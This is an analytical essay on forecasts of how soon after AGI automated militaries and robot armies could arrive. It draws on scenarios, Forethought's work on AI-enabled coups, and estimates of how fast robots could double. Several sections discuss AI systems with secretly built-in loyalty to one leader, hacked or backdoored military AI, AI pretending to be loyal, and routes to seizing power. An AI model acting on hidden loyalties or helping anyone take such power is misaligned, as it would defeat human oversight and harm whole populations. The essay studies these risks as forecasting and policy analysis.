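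One reader objected that growth in the scenario was far too slow, and expected that within a year or two a robot economy would be doubling as fast as grass grows. Rudolf replied that AI keeps improving in the story, but by then "basically nothing is bottlenecked by raw intelligence anymore". They disagreed about how far better thinking can replace physical trials and materials, and neither had data to settle it.

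In one scenario, the American military can field hundreds of millions of small drones and millions of robot soldiers by about 2034. That is seven years after OpenAI declares AGI and four years after AI reaches human level at long projects. The law that gives local businesses control of consumer robot services slows the spread of household robots, but it exempts defence.

In Rudolf's scenario, China starts automating most of its military in the early 2030s so that the Communist Party will stay in control even if its human troops become unreliable. By the mid-2030s, police drones watch people almost everywhere except in the poorest countries. Rudolf doesn't say when robots take over arrests and the rest of police work.

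In one scenario, rulers in much of the developing world have bought enough military robots, drones and surveillance technology by about 2036 to remove the threat of rebellion or a coup. Some of these countries have no robot industry, so their lag depends less on domestic factories than on whether the United States or China will sell to them. India, Bangladesh and Brazil instead ban robots altogether.

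### The three scenarios compared

| Scenario | Starting milestone | Robot numbers | Main limit | Robot army or police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AGI in 2027, superintelligence in 2028 or 2029 | Billions of drones, undated | Algorithms, then testing and early production | Both described, neither dated |
| *Android Dreams* | Human-level virtual AI in 2029 | Over 100,000 at one company by 2030; more robots than people by 2045 | Data and integration, then manufacturing | Combat robots between 2031 and 2045, with human approval of violence; no robot police |
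| *A History of the Future* | Company declares AGI in 2027 | 40 million humanoids shipped in 2033 | Data, then energy, land, materials and regulation | Millions of robot soldiers by about 2034; police drones by the mid-2030s |

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and *Android Dreams* both expect capable robots within a few years of AGI, so they disagree less than their dates suggest. But *Situational Awareness* treats solving robotics as the hard part, with factories to follow, while *Android Dreams* expects building and installing the robots to take most of the time. Rudolf's lag to a robot army is shorter than the 16 years in *Android Dreams* partly because an army needs millions of robots, not billions.

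### What a scenario can show

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is consistent. To write one, the author has to work out what each step requires, and readers can check the numbers against each other, as with Waytek's revenue or the humanoids of 2045. If a scenario passes these checks, its outcome is at least not absurd.

A scenario with dates can't show how likely its outcome is. In *Global Trends 2030*, the US National Intelligence Council said that predicting the future was impossible and instead offered a framework for thinking about possible futures (McCray, 2012).

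Adding detail to a scenario makes it less probable, even though it makes it more convincing. If a scenario has six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, the whole sequence has a 26% chance. The chance of a robot army by the final date could be higher, because a country could also get one by a route that nobody wrote down. To estimate it, a forecaster would have to add up the chances of all the routes, including the dull ones that few people write scenarios about, such as those in which a parts shortage lasts a decade.

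These scenarios are also not independent of each other. *Android Dreams* credits both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* as inspiration and borrows the name OpenBrain. Any agreement between their dates may be due to the writers having read each other's work.

Forecasts with specific dates are easier to check. By the end of 2030, it should be clear whether any American company has 100,000 AI-controlled robots working in laundries and warehouses, and by the end of 2031, whether anyone is shipping household humanoids at a rate of a million a year. Aschenbrenner's "few years" will be hard to test before about 2034.

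## When analyses of AI-enabled coups expect automated militaries

People who analyse how AI could help someone seize power have mostly avoided giving dates, unlike scenario writers. The main analysis, *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, April 2025), sets out the conditions under which AI systems loyal to one leader could replace soldiers, but gives no expected year. Davidson has since been a little more specific in several long interviews.

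### What they date and what they leave open

Forethought reports that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass top human experts within 5 or 10 years, which means by 2030 or 2035. The forecasts behind these dates are about AI in general. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might arrive within a few thousand days, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave 5 to 10 years for human-level AI. Forethought's definition of such AI assumes that it can also control robot soldiers, so the lag between the two is zero by assumption and the dates are not separate forecasts for robot soldiers.

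One of Forethought's illustrative scenarios starts in 2030, when the American government sets up a single project to build superintelligence. The military is "soon" using drones and tanks that are secretly loyal to the project's director, but the scenario gives no more precise timing.

Davidson sounded most confident about the speed of military automation in the Future of Life Institute's interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025), which the Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast as *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. He granted that fully replacing soldiers and commanders might seem a long way off, but expected AI to control a surprising amount of military power "surprisingly soon". He was vaguer when talking to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He expected nearly all military power to end up in fully automated systems "in the fullness of time", and called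 the speed of that change a big question.

| Event | Timing given | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses top human experts, including at controlling robot soldiers | Plausibly within 5 or 10 years of April 2025 | Forethought |
| AI beats the best people at skills useful for gaining power, such as designing weapons | "Maybe in the next few years" | 80,000 Hours |
| AI goes from no help with military research to hundreds of millions of expert-level researchers | Possibly within a couple of years | 80,000 Hours |
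| Automated military systems follow the first superhuman AI in a laboratory | Possibly years later | 80,000 Hours |
| AI controls surprising amounts of military power | "Surprisingly soon" | The Cognitive Revolution |
| Most military power is fully automated | "In the fullness of time" | 80,000 Hours |
| A large automated industry switches to making weapons | "Within a few months" | 80,000 Hours |

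Davidson's "years later" remark comes closest to an estimate of the lag. He said that someone could tamper with the first superhuman AI long before any army had robots to corrupt, and that its loyalties might pass to military systems only years afterwards. He meant this more as a warning that safeguards have to start early than as a forecast, but it allows for a much longer gap than either ending of *AI 2027* does.

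Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, gives Davidson's estimate of the risk of an AI-enabled coup as roughly 10% over the next 30 years, compared with perhaps 2% without AI. Davidson was warier when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He said that any specific percentage would be made up, and only that he wouldn't be confident the chance of a tiny group seizing the United States was below 1%. These answers are little help in estimating when robot armies might arrive, because the 30-year window runs to 2055 and some of the coups Davidson has in mind need no robots.

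He is clearer about which threshold matters. In The Cognitive Revolution he describes a "phase shift" when machines replace people completely, because a leader whose soldiers merely use AI still needs the soldiers. He also thinks a coup could succeed before the whole army is automated. These claims are compatible if machines have to replace everyone in a unit but not everyone in the army. An army could then buy more and more AI for years with little political effect, and become dangerous once a modest part of it could operate without people.

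### Automating an existing army

Forethought worries most about a state automating its existing army. The machines might obey one person because officials designed them to, because someone secretly built in that loyalty, or because a hacker took control. In each case the state must first have deployed autonomous weapons widely, so the timing of such a coup depends on robot production and on how quickly the army accepts the machines.

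An AI-enabled coup may not require replacing every soldier. Forethought lists past coups by very small forces: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten in Ghana in 1981. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson thought it would be enough if 10% of the AI systems were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

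A smaller threshold brings the date forward by only a few years. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, so replacing a tenth of them one for one would take 130,000 robots. If yearly output doubled every year from the 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimate for 2025, and a single army received every robot, it would have 130,000 early in 2028 and 1.3 million in the spring of 2031. Cutting the requirement by 90% would therefore shorten the wait by about three years, or about half that if output doubled every six months. These calculations don't account for whether the robots would be capable soldiers.

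Humanoid robots may be the wrong thing to count. Davidson told AXRP that robot soldiers replacing people one for one are "just a simplification". He expects hundreds of AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment, so an army could draw on drones and vehicles, which are produced in much larger numbers than humanoids. This variety would also make the army harder to subvert. A company that wanted secret control would have to influence many separate systems while contractors checked the designs and military security staff looked for foreign tampering. Davidson thinks this might be too difficult. Automated armies could therefore arrive well before anyone could secretly take one over.

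### Building a private force

Davidson's smallest number is for a force built outside the army. Wiblin had been picturing millions or tens of millions of drones, but Davidson replied that it might take "maybe as few as just 10,000", provided the AI was also very good at political strategy, according to 80,000 Hours.

Production would hardly delay a force of that size. At the rates Denain and Rivière estimate for 2025, the world took five and a half hours to make 10,000 drones of all kinds and would have taken seven and a half months to make 10,000 humanoids. If Davidson's figure is right, the date depends on when AI becomes capable enough and on whether the existing army would stand aside.

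There are good reasons to doubt that 10,000 drones would be enough. Davidson bases the figure only on the small size of some past coups, and those involved a country's own soldiers. He told AXRP that he finds Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* fairly convincing on why coups succeed. Singh argues that soldiers avoid fighting each other and side with whoever they expect to win, so a faction can prevail if the rest of the army believes it already has broad military support. A company using drones could not claim to speak for the army in this way. Filan pointed out that, as far as either man knew, no weapons maker had ever used its own fighter planes to take over a country. Davidson answered that weapons makers had always needed the army's soldiers to operate the weapons, and would have had to conspire with rival suppliers. A single dominant AI company with autonomous weapons would not need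 the soldiers or the rivals. This explains why the past may be a poor guide, but it doesn't show that 10,000 drones would be enough.

Forethought considers a secret build-up by a chief executive riskier and less plausible than a slower route, in which a company openly becomes an industrial giant. The company would use its AI to improve manufacturing, energy and robotics, and economic growth would bring it public support. Davidson thinks that such an industry could then switch to weapons within a few months, and that the threat of switching might be enough. By contrast, he says, competition lawsuits often take many years and new laws can also take years, so a government that relied on either could act too late.

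The comparison leaves out most of the time involved, because the few months begin only once the company owns a vast automated industry. Building that industry would require mass-producing robots on a scale nobody has reached. Even a few months for the switch is optimistic by current standards, since it is shorter than the factory latency Denain and Rivière expect in China, though factories full of adaptable robots might well switch faster. A government that still commanded an army would also have quicker remedies than a lawsuit. Davidson accepts that the danger would be much smaller if officials could see at every stage what the company's machines were able to do.

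Davidson also told AXRP that a superintelligence might design weapons so advanced that a few automated factories could make enough of them. This would need relatively little physical infrastructure, but he says it depends on the more "sci-fi-esque" claims about superintelligence. Anyone who accepts those claims could expect a very short lag, which would depend on how fast research went rather than how fast factories could produce.

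### Dismantling checks from within

An elected leader can remove the limits on his own power without robots. Davidson's examples are Venezuela and Hungary, where leaders did this without AI or robots. AI could help such a leader by improving his political strategy and by replacing civil servants who might refuse instructions.

This route is slow. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that almost all the checks on power in Venezuela disappeared over the 10 or 20 years after Hugo Chávez's rise to power. He finds it hard to see how the same process could quickly give a US leader full control of the armed forces. Amending the Constitution takes large majorities in Congress and the agreement of most states, and senators serve six-year terms, so even repeated landslides would take years to have their full effect. A leader might go faster by bullying the courts into accepting a new legislature, as happened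 in Venezuela.

Davidson also suggests that a leader could stop partway and use his new powers to push through careless automation of the army. He would then need robots after all, but fewer officials would be able to delay them. This political decline could bring an automated army sooner even if factories built robots no faster.

### Taking power and keeping it

All the figures for small forces concern taking power. Governing afterwards without people's cooperation would require far more machines. On AXRP, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. He told 80,000 Hours that if the army alone were automated, a coup in the United States would still cause uproar and bring the country to a halt.

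He gives two reasons why the new rulers might survive protests and a general strike. Soldiers are often unwilling to fire on protesters, but machines built to follow instructions would do so if ordered. And if robots could run the economy, a strike would be less effective. Suppressing protests would take a robot army, or part of one, whereas breaking a general strike would take enough robots to do the work of a nation, so when that becomes possible depends on how fast the number of robots can grow.

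Wiblin thought it might not come to that, because people who believed resistance was hopeless would probably go back to work. Davidson added that a million drones could follow individuals to make sure they did. With only about one drone for every 340 Americans, this surveillance would have to work mainly through fear. A million drones is a hundred times the force he suggested for the coup itself, but only about three weeks of the world's drone output in 2025.

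### Why states might hurry

Davidson expects rivalry to eventually push armies to automate, because once machines are faster, smarter and more precise than soldiers, an army that still relies on soldiers will lose to one that has replaced them. Forethought adds that AI could make weapons improve so quickly that even a short delay would be dangerous. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring as much AI progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research as in the previous three years. If weapons research sped up in a similar way, a year of extra testing might leave an army a generation behind. But weapons also have to be built and tested, so they are unlikely to improve as fast as software.

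War or the fear of war would weaken scrutiny further. Forethought also mentions pandemics, natural disasters and political instability, when a head of state might deploy AI under emergency powers.

The law might delay robot armies less than people assume. Davidson thinks a robot army that obeyed only the president would violate the spirit of the American Constitution, but he told AXRP that he couldn't be confident the text forbids it, since nobody wrote it with robots in mind. Filan thought the Supreme Court's preference for the literal text made this problem worse. The obvious safeguard is to build machines that refuse illegal orders, but Wiblin said commanders might object that a weapon that pauses mid-battle to check whether an order is legal is a liability, and insist that it obey.

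Davidson cites the growing use of AI-controlled drones in recent wars as evidence that armies adopt such technology quickly. Drones show how fast an army will adopt a machine that helps it fight, but they are weaker evidence of how fast it will replace people, because drones still need human crews.

### Why they might wait

Wiblin mainly objected that people would see the danger coming. Congress has a large say in what the American military buys, and its members don't want to lose their power to a president or a general. They could delay automation until they were satisfied that it was safe. Even officials who never thought about coups would worry that a foreign power might hack an army run by a single AI.

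Davidson agrees that people would raise the alarm and that governments would take precautions. But he expects the critics to be at a disadvantage, because they would be warning of a hidden loyalty that nobody had found, while their opponents could point to a rival that was visibly arming. He also expects the scale of the danger to remain unclear and powerful groups to keep pushing for automation regardless.

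These are plausible reasons to expect poor safeguards, but less convincing reasons to expect speed, because a legislature that is overruled on safety can still take years to approve budgets, contracts and trials. Davidson doesn't estimate how long a hurried government would need for any of these steps. His argument better supports the prediction that armies will automate eventually, and probably before they are ready, than the prediction that they will do so "surprisingly soon".

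Filan suggested another reason for delay, which is that anyone planning to use AI to seize power would have to worry that the AI was only pretending to be loyal. A company that could hide a loyalty in its AI would know this was possible, and might hesitate to put the same system in charge of weapons. Davidson agreed that real fear of this would slow deployment, but he didn't expect much of it because he thinks AI companies will spread their systems everywhere regardless.

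Authoritarian governments have fewer people who could object. Davidson told AXRP that the leaders of China and Russia already have so much power that he finds it hard to see what would stop them from deploying loyal machines. He thinks refusing to sell them advanced AI would only delay deployment, because he expects China to develop its own and sell it to other autocracies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin had suggested that generals and senior party members have a reason to resist, since they would be giving up their own influence. Davidson agreed, and thinks their best chance is to act while the leader still needs them.

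Delaying automation for fear of a coup could also backfire, Davidson warns, because a private company with better machines might overtake the army. A leader who expected a rival to build a loyal force might also decide to build one sooner. Fear of a coup could therefore lengthen the lag in a country where people responded by restraining each other, and shorten it in one where they raced to build such forces first.

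## Calculations of how fast robots could multiply

Davidson's largest robot forces, such as one that could keep a country running through a general strike, depend on how quickly machines could make more machines. Several researchers have used prices and industrial statistics to estimate doubling times, mostly between a few months and two years. To turn a doubling time into a date, a forecaster also needs a starting number of robots and the day they become able to do the work.

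### Shulman's argument from car factories

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman estimated that the car industry could make a billion human-sized robots a year if it switched to robots and produced the same weight of machinery. He starts from a point at which AI has taken over AI research and brainpower is abundant, but bodies, especially hands, are scarce. At the time of the interview, the world was making a few hundred thousand industrial robots a year, and some of the better ones cost about $50,000. The car industry was making more than 60 million cars a year and taking in over $2 trillion.

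That is about 17 robots for each car, whereas *AI 2027* assumes one. Converting by weight gives a high estimate, since the car industry's revenue comes to only about $2,000 per robot for a billion robots. At $50,000 each, the same revenue would buy only 40 million. Shulman granted that high-end robots cost more per kilogram than cars, but he expected the cost to fall because most factory wages pay for skill and judgement, which AI would supply.

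The difference hardly matters for a robot army, since at 40 million robots a year, production would match the 1.3 million Americans on active duty in under two weeks. It matters much more for Shulman's next claim, that robots could outproduce all human arms and legs in less than a year. Running around the clock, 40 million robots could work as many hours as roughly 175 million people, but the world has billions of workers.

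Shulman then asked how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to duplicate itself. A top factory worker who never stopped might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year, so a $50,000 robot doing the same work would pay for itself in months. Patel pointed out that this was a financial return, and Shulman agreed that the physical return would be different.

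The main difference is the cost of the factory. A company that expects to use a factory for ten years charges about a tenth of its cost to each year's output. If the whole industrial system has to double in one year, that year's output has to cover nearly the factory's whole cost, so capital costs rise about tenfold. Shulman expected mass production, better designs and doing without human thinking to save at least as much. He concluded that the number of robots would double in less than a year at first, and later in months.

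Both tenfold figures are round numbers from a conversation. The extra capital cost applies from the first doubling, but the savings from mass production come only after the industry has grown. Shulman could therefore be right about the later doublings and too optimistic about the early ones, which matter most for the lag.

### How long a factory takes to produce its own value

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Rose Hadshar, replaces some of these guesses with statistics. They describe it as a rough research note. They expect AI-directed human labour to raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work, and they estimate how fast the robots could then double in number. They start by assuming AI that can control a robot as well as people control their own bodies, with no other change in physical technology.

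One of Davidson and Hadshar's methods compares the value of a factory with the value it adds each year. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could produce new equipment worth as much as itself in a year, while one that adds half as much would need two years. American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value, and dividing the capital by the value added gives about two years. Davidson and Hadshar printed this ratio upside down, as they did the one for their other method, and wrote billions instead of trillions, but their conclusions match the correct versions.

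They then adjust the two-year doubling time. Many factories take more than a year to build, which would lengthen it slightly. The calculation also ignores the cost of labour, roughly half the total, but they expect the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this. Finally, they assume that superhuman management and robot control would cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

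Value added is a better measure than the weight test in *AI 2027*, because it leaves out the steel, glass and electricity that a factory buys from others. But it counts a dollar of breakfast cereal the same as a dollar of machine tools, and a food plant can't make robots. The figures also cover only manufacturing. A growing robot industry would need more power stations, which take a lot of capital per dollar of electricity they sell, so including them would lengthen the doubling time.

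Most of the reduction from two years to one comes from the assumption about better management. Davidson and Hadshar reason that AI could double the average worker's productivity and triple the average firm's, then reduce the combined sixfold gain because factories are hard to build quickly. In a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that AI could close about a third of the productivity gap between the best and worst plants in an industry, and finds that this would speed up growth only modestly. If he is right about management, the doubling time would stay closer to two years unless running the plants around the clock made up the difference.

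### How soon a robot repays its cost

For their other method, Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots as capable as people became available tomorrow. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under expert direction, be twice as productive per hour, so it would do $240,000 worth of work a year. Humanoid robots cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to produce, and one that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

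Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short, for the reason Shulman gave. The $100,000 includes a charge for using an existing factory, but robots that double quickly need new factories. If that charge normally spreads the cost over ten years, a one-year doubling time multiplies it by ten and a two-year doubling time by five. Building quickly also costs more. They therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years. They then lower it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the human cognitive labour that might make up half the cost of a robot.

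Their rule for factory costs provides a check on this range, but the result depends on how much of a robot's price pays for the factory, which they don't estimate. The table applies the rule to a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, and then halves all the costs.

| Share of the robot's price that pays for the factory | Doubling time | Doubling time if all costs halve |
|---|---|---|
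| One fifth | 13 months | 9 months |
| Half | 19 months | 13 months |
| All | 24 months | 17 months |

The range of one to two years is sound. The last reduction is too large, because halving the costs shortens the doubling time by less than half. Faster doubling leaves less time to pay for each factory, which cancels part of the saving. "About a year" is a fair summary of the right-hand column, but "or less" is correct only if factories are a small part of the cost.

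A deeper problem is that the $240,000 comes from today's wages. Employers pay $40,000 for a year of manual work because workers are scarce, and they would pay much less once robots were common. The robot would be just as useful on a building site, but its earnings would no longer show how quickly industry could build another one. Davidson and Hadshar give this method less weight than the one based on factory values.

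The note isn't consistent about its conclusion. In the main text the initial doubling time is "on the order of a year", while the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". Over six years, a stock that doubles every year grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every three years grows fourfold. The slower figure fits experience better. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong, and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

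### Would the doublings get faster?

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. A learning curve describes this improvement as the number of times production has to double for the cost to halve. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if robots became twice as easy to make, their growth rate would double, so each round of growth would take less time than the last.

Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy learning curve for robots. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates that one doubling of production halves the cost of robots, but it doesn't publish its raw data. To halve their costs, computer hardware and similar industries have needed 1 to 2.5 doublings, energy industries 2 to 10, and the economy as a whole about 3. Davidson and Hadshar settle on 1 to 5 doublings for robots.

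The next table shows what this range would mean if the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled each time the cost halved.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for a 32-fold increase | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 5 years | 10 years |
| 5 | 5 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 4 years | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 1.9 years | 2 years |

A country with 40,000 capable robots would need five doublings, a 32-fold increase, to have about as many robots as the United States has people on active duty. Learning at the economy's average rate would speed up this growth, but would shorten it by only a year. Learning matters much more for an industrial explosion, which goes through many more doublings.

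Learning curves describe falling costs, and a cheaper factory doesn't necessarily go up any faster. Binder gives a simple formula for this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If capital could grow at a rate *a* with no delays, but new equipment takes *L* years to enter service, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

When the delay is short compared with the doubling time, *g* is close to *a*. As growth speeds up, the delay matters more and further savings increase growth less. Suppose robots would double every 12 months with no delay. With a six-month delay, they would double about every 16 months. Making them eight times easier to produce would cut the doubling time to about four months with the delay, compared with a month and a half without it.

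The figure for the whole economy is based on research spending rather than the number of goods produced, so Davidson and Hadshar have to assume that robot research would double whenever the number of robots did.

They also extend the curves much further, to see how fast robots might double before the Earth ran out of energy for them. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as anyone has made. By then, robots would double every few days on their cautious assumption and in less than a second on their most aggressive one. No factory could work that fast, so the curve must stop holding before then. Davidson and Hadshar rely more on biology for their upper limit of doubling in days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. An army would need far fewer robots than this,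 and would need them long before growth reached any such limit.

### Binder's model of a whole economy

A robot factory can double only if its suppliers and their suppliers expand too. Binder tries to include the whole supply chain. He combines the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with data on the buildings and equipment each industry owns.

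His calculation divides every industry's output among three uses:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists how much each industry produces in a year. *A* gives the materials and services that industries use up per dollar of output, *D* gives the equipment they must replace as it wears out, and *B* gives the capital they need. Binder looks for the highest growth rate, *g*, at which all the industries can expand together if nobody consumes anything. John von Neumann worked out how to find it.

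For example, suppose an economy has a single industry, and each dollar of output uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 10 cents of equipment, which leaves 40 cents to invest. If producing a dollar a year requires 80 cents of capital, the economy can grow at a continuous rate of 50% a year and double in about 17 months. With hundreds of industries, the calculation also gives the size each must be so that none limits the growth of the others.

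Binder adds robots and data centres to the tables to replace workers. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it runs almost constantly. He assumes no new technology beyond what automation itself requires. The technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, then adds realistic costs one at a time. The table converts the series' growth rates into doubling times.

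| Cost added | Plants as busy as today | Plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 18 months | 14 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 months | 26 months |

This agrees with the summary in Binder's article, where output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvests only half its output, he gives a doubling time of 20 months. The longer times in the last row come from a standard economic model of how much people would choose to save. Binder thinks competition between countries and companies would push saving above that level.

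His model also shows why payback times can mislead. In it, a robot pays for itself in about six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double because even cheap robots need buildings, machine tools and power. Robots are only 1.4% of the output of his fastest-growing economy, while construction and machinery together make up more than a third.

In the article, Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't change the growth rate significantly. But his technical results show that if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time at today's level of plant use rises from 1.2 years to 2.1. The economy would still grow extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but over six years it would expand about sevenfold instead of about 32-fold.

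Energy could also slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and burning coal on the necessary scale would be catastrophic for the climate. For plants running day and night, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives doubling times of about 17 months on nuclear power and 18 months on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, compared with 11 months on fossil fuels. A commenter objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

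Input-output analysis has predicted well in ordinary conditions. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. His forecast is decent evidence that input-output tables describe real supply chains. But the American economy wasn't doubling every year in the late 1940s, so his forecast is little evidence of what would happen if every industry tried to expand at once.

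Agreement between Binder's answer and the earlier ones is also weaker support than it looks, because Binder was one of the two people who suggested the factory-value method to Davidson and Hadshar, and Davidson commented on drafts of Binder's series. All of the calculations use American data. Binder found similar rates for most of the other rich countries he checked, but he couldn't find reliable data for China, which has by far the most robot factories. He expects China could grow somewhat faster because its industry uses more labour.

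### Older methods could be faster

Binder's estimate of a yearly doubling assumes the production methods of 2017. Companies chose those methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought a lot of long-lasting machinery to save labour. With cheap robot workers, they could build simpler plants, which would take less time to duplicate. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more equipment. By his calculation, the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947.

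He estimates that output could double every four to eight months if companies could choose the best method from any period, build cheaper equipment that wore out sooner, and manage every plant well. He is most confident about removing things that exist only for human workers, such as offices and payroll departments. With that change alone, output would double every nine to ten months.

His calculation omits the time needed to achieve the rest of the gain. Nobody sells the machinery of a 1947 steel mill any more, so engineers would have to redesign it and toolmakers would have to start making it again. AI could do the design work quickly, but the first new plants would probably copy existing ones. A doubling time of four to eight months is therefore more plausible for later doublings than for the first few million robots.

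### The first doubling takes several years

These doubling times describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry, so none of them applies on the day AGI arrives. In the American economy, machinery would first have to grow from 1.1% of output to about 17%, construction from under 5% to nearly 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to almost 7%. Until then, the shortage of machine tools and steel limits how many factories anyone can build, including factories that make machine tools.

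Binder models this transition separately in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, simplifying the economy to 71 sectors. An imaginary planner decides where to invest but can't let people's consumption fall below its present level. Binder uses energy production to measure the size of the economy, because everything else needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. The table gives years from full automation, assuming new plants start work at once.

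| Energy production compared with today | Plants as busy as today | Plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times as much | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times as much | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

Realistic construction delays raise the 2.4 years to about four. With a half-year delay and half of output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Applying the yearly doubling from the start would give about 20-fold growth over those first 4.3 years, when the economy would actually only double.

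Robots multiply much faster than energy because they start from almost none. Their number reaches tens of millions within the first few years, passing 20 million around the fourth year, and hundreds of millions by the eighth if plants run day and night. These figures also leave out construction delays, and Binder says to allow extra time for the first robot factories to open. His technical series counts working robots, while his later article describes production rising to "tens of millions of units within a few years". The two are close at this stage, since a stock of 20 million that doubles every year requires production of about 14 million robots a year, even if none wear out.

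A robot army could therefore come well before the economy doubles. Two million robots, a tenth of the 20 million, would outnumber all the Americans on active duty. The 20 million is the number that would best serve growth, and a government could order more by building fewer power stations and steelworks. But most of Binder's robots are industrial machines, so an army would need its own designs and production lines. It would also have to compete for parts and machine tools with investors, whose spending he expects to push up the prices of physical goods at first.

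How much the country invests affects the wait less than one might expect. Binder considers a simpler case in which investors put a fixed share of national income, *s*, into an automated sector that grows at a rate *g* and reinvests everything it makes. If a dollar of yearly output requires *k* dollars of capital, the sector matches the rest of the economy after

*T* = ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) / *g*

years. With 13% of national income, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, this takes about five years. With 0.1% it takes about twelve. The automated sector soon provides most of its own investment, so a determined government without much money would be delayed but not shut out.

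Binder also tests whether taking apart existing buildings and equipment would help, and finds that it would bring the doubling of energy production forward by a few months at most. Much of the country's capital is in housing, shops and hospitals, which people still need and which contain little that a factory could use. This finding is compatible with *AI 2027*, which relies heavily on converted car plants, because converting them could produce a lot of robots quickly without doing much to double the electricity supply.

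### Missing parts, investors and years

These calculations start after the robots are invented. Binder told a commenter that he assumes the research needed to create AI and robot workers is finished. Davidson and Hadshar likewise start from AI that can already control a robot as well as people control their bodies. If reaching that point takes three years after AGI, those years add to the calculated time, unless factory building starts before then.

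Broad categories can also hide a shortage of one part. The same commenter thought the most advanced chips could be the main obstacle, because the industry that makes them is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of an economy's capital and that producers could make up for long waits by building more. But he admitted that he hadn't studied this in detail and that the problem might be hidden within a larger sector. Gearboxes and other scarce robot parts raise the same problem. A table that combines them with ordinary machinery puts a press for car doors in the same category as a precision grinder, so it can't show whether one of them would run out.

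Tasks that robots can't do are a smaller problem at this stage. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining job, which is reasonable for simple physical work but not for jobs that take years to master.

Another reader asked Binder who would buy all the output, since people can't use a new car every other day. Others replied that governments might buy it for an arms race, which has no natural limit. That is a good answer for robot armies, but then the fast growth rate depends on a political decision. Without an arms race, households decide how much to save, and the last row of Binder's table, with doubling times of two to three years, is a better guide.

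Binder's planner also knows from the first day what to build and where. Real investors would wait for evidence that the robots worked, build too many of some factories and too few of others, and sometimes go bankrupt, so his figures are closest to the fastest transition the country's equipment would allow. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood".

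Binder replies to worries about slow adoption that nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of delay are a "rounding error" next to that. This is fair if the question is when the industrial explosion will happen, but the lag starts when AGI arrives. Binder expects it to take only a few years from then to reach tens of millions of robots, so three more years could nearly double the lag. One participant in Asterisk's discussion expected 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots. Binder's model reaches hundreds of millions in eight years, so even a modest delay in adoption would remove most of the difference between the two estimates.

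## The interim stage: people doing physical work under AI direction

The growth calculations start with robots that can already do the work. Until such robots exist in large numbers, several authors expect a stage of AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work under detailed, real-time instruction from AI. A country already has millions of people who could do this work. Directing them this way could allow robot factories to be built a few years sooner, but a government would still need soldiers and police officers who were willing to obey.

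### Why it would come before robots

Forethought puts AI-directed human labour first because it needs advances only in cognitive ability. Companies already have documents, meeting notes and screen recordings that show how people do office work, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. A company that trains a powerful AI can also run millions of copies of it at once, but it would need years to build a million humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

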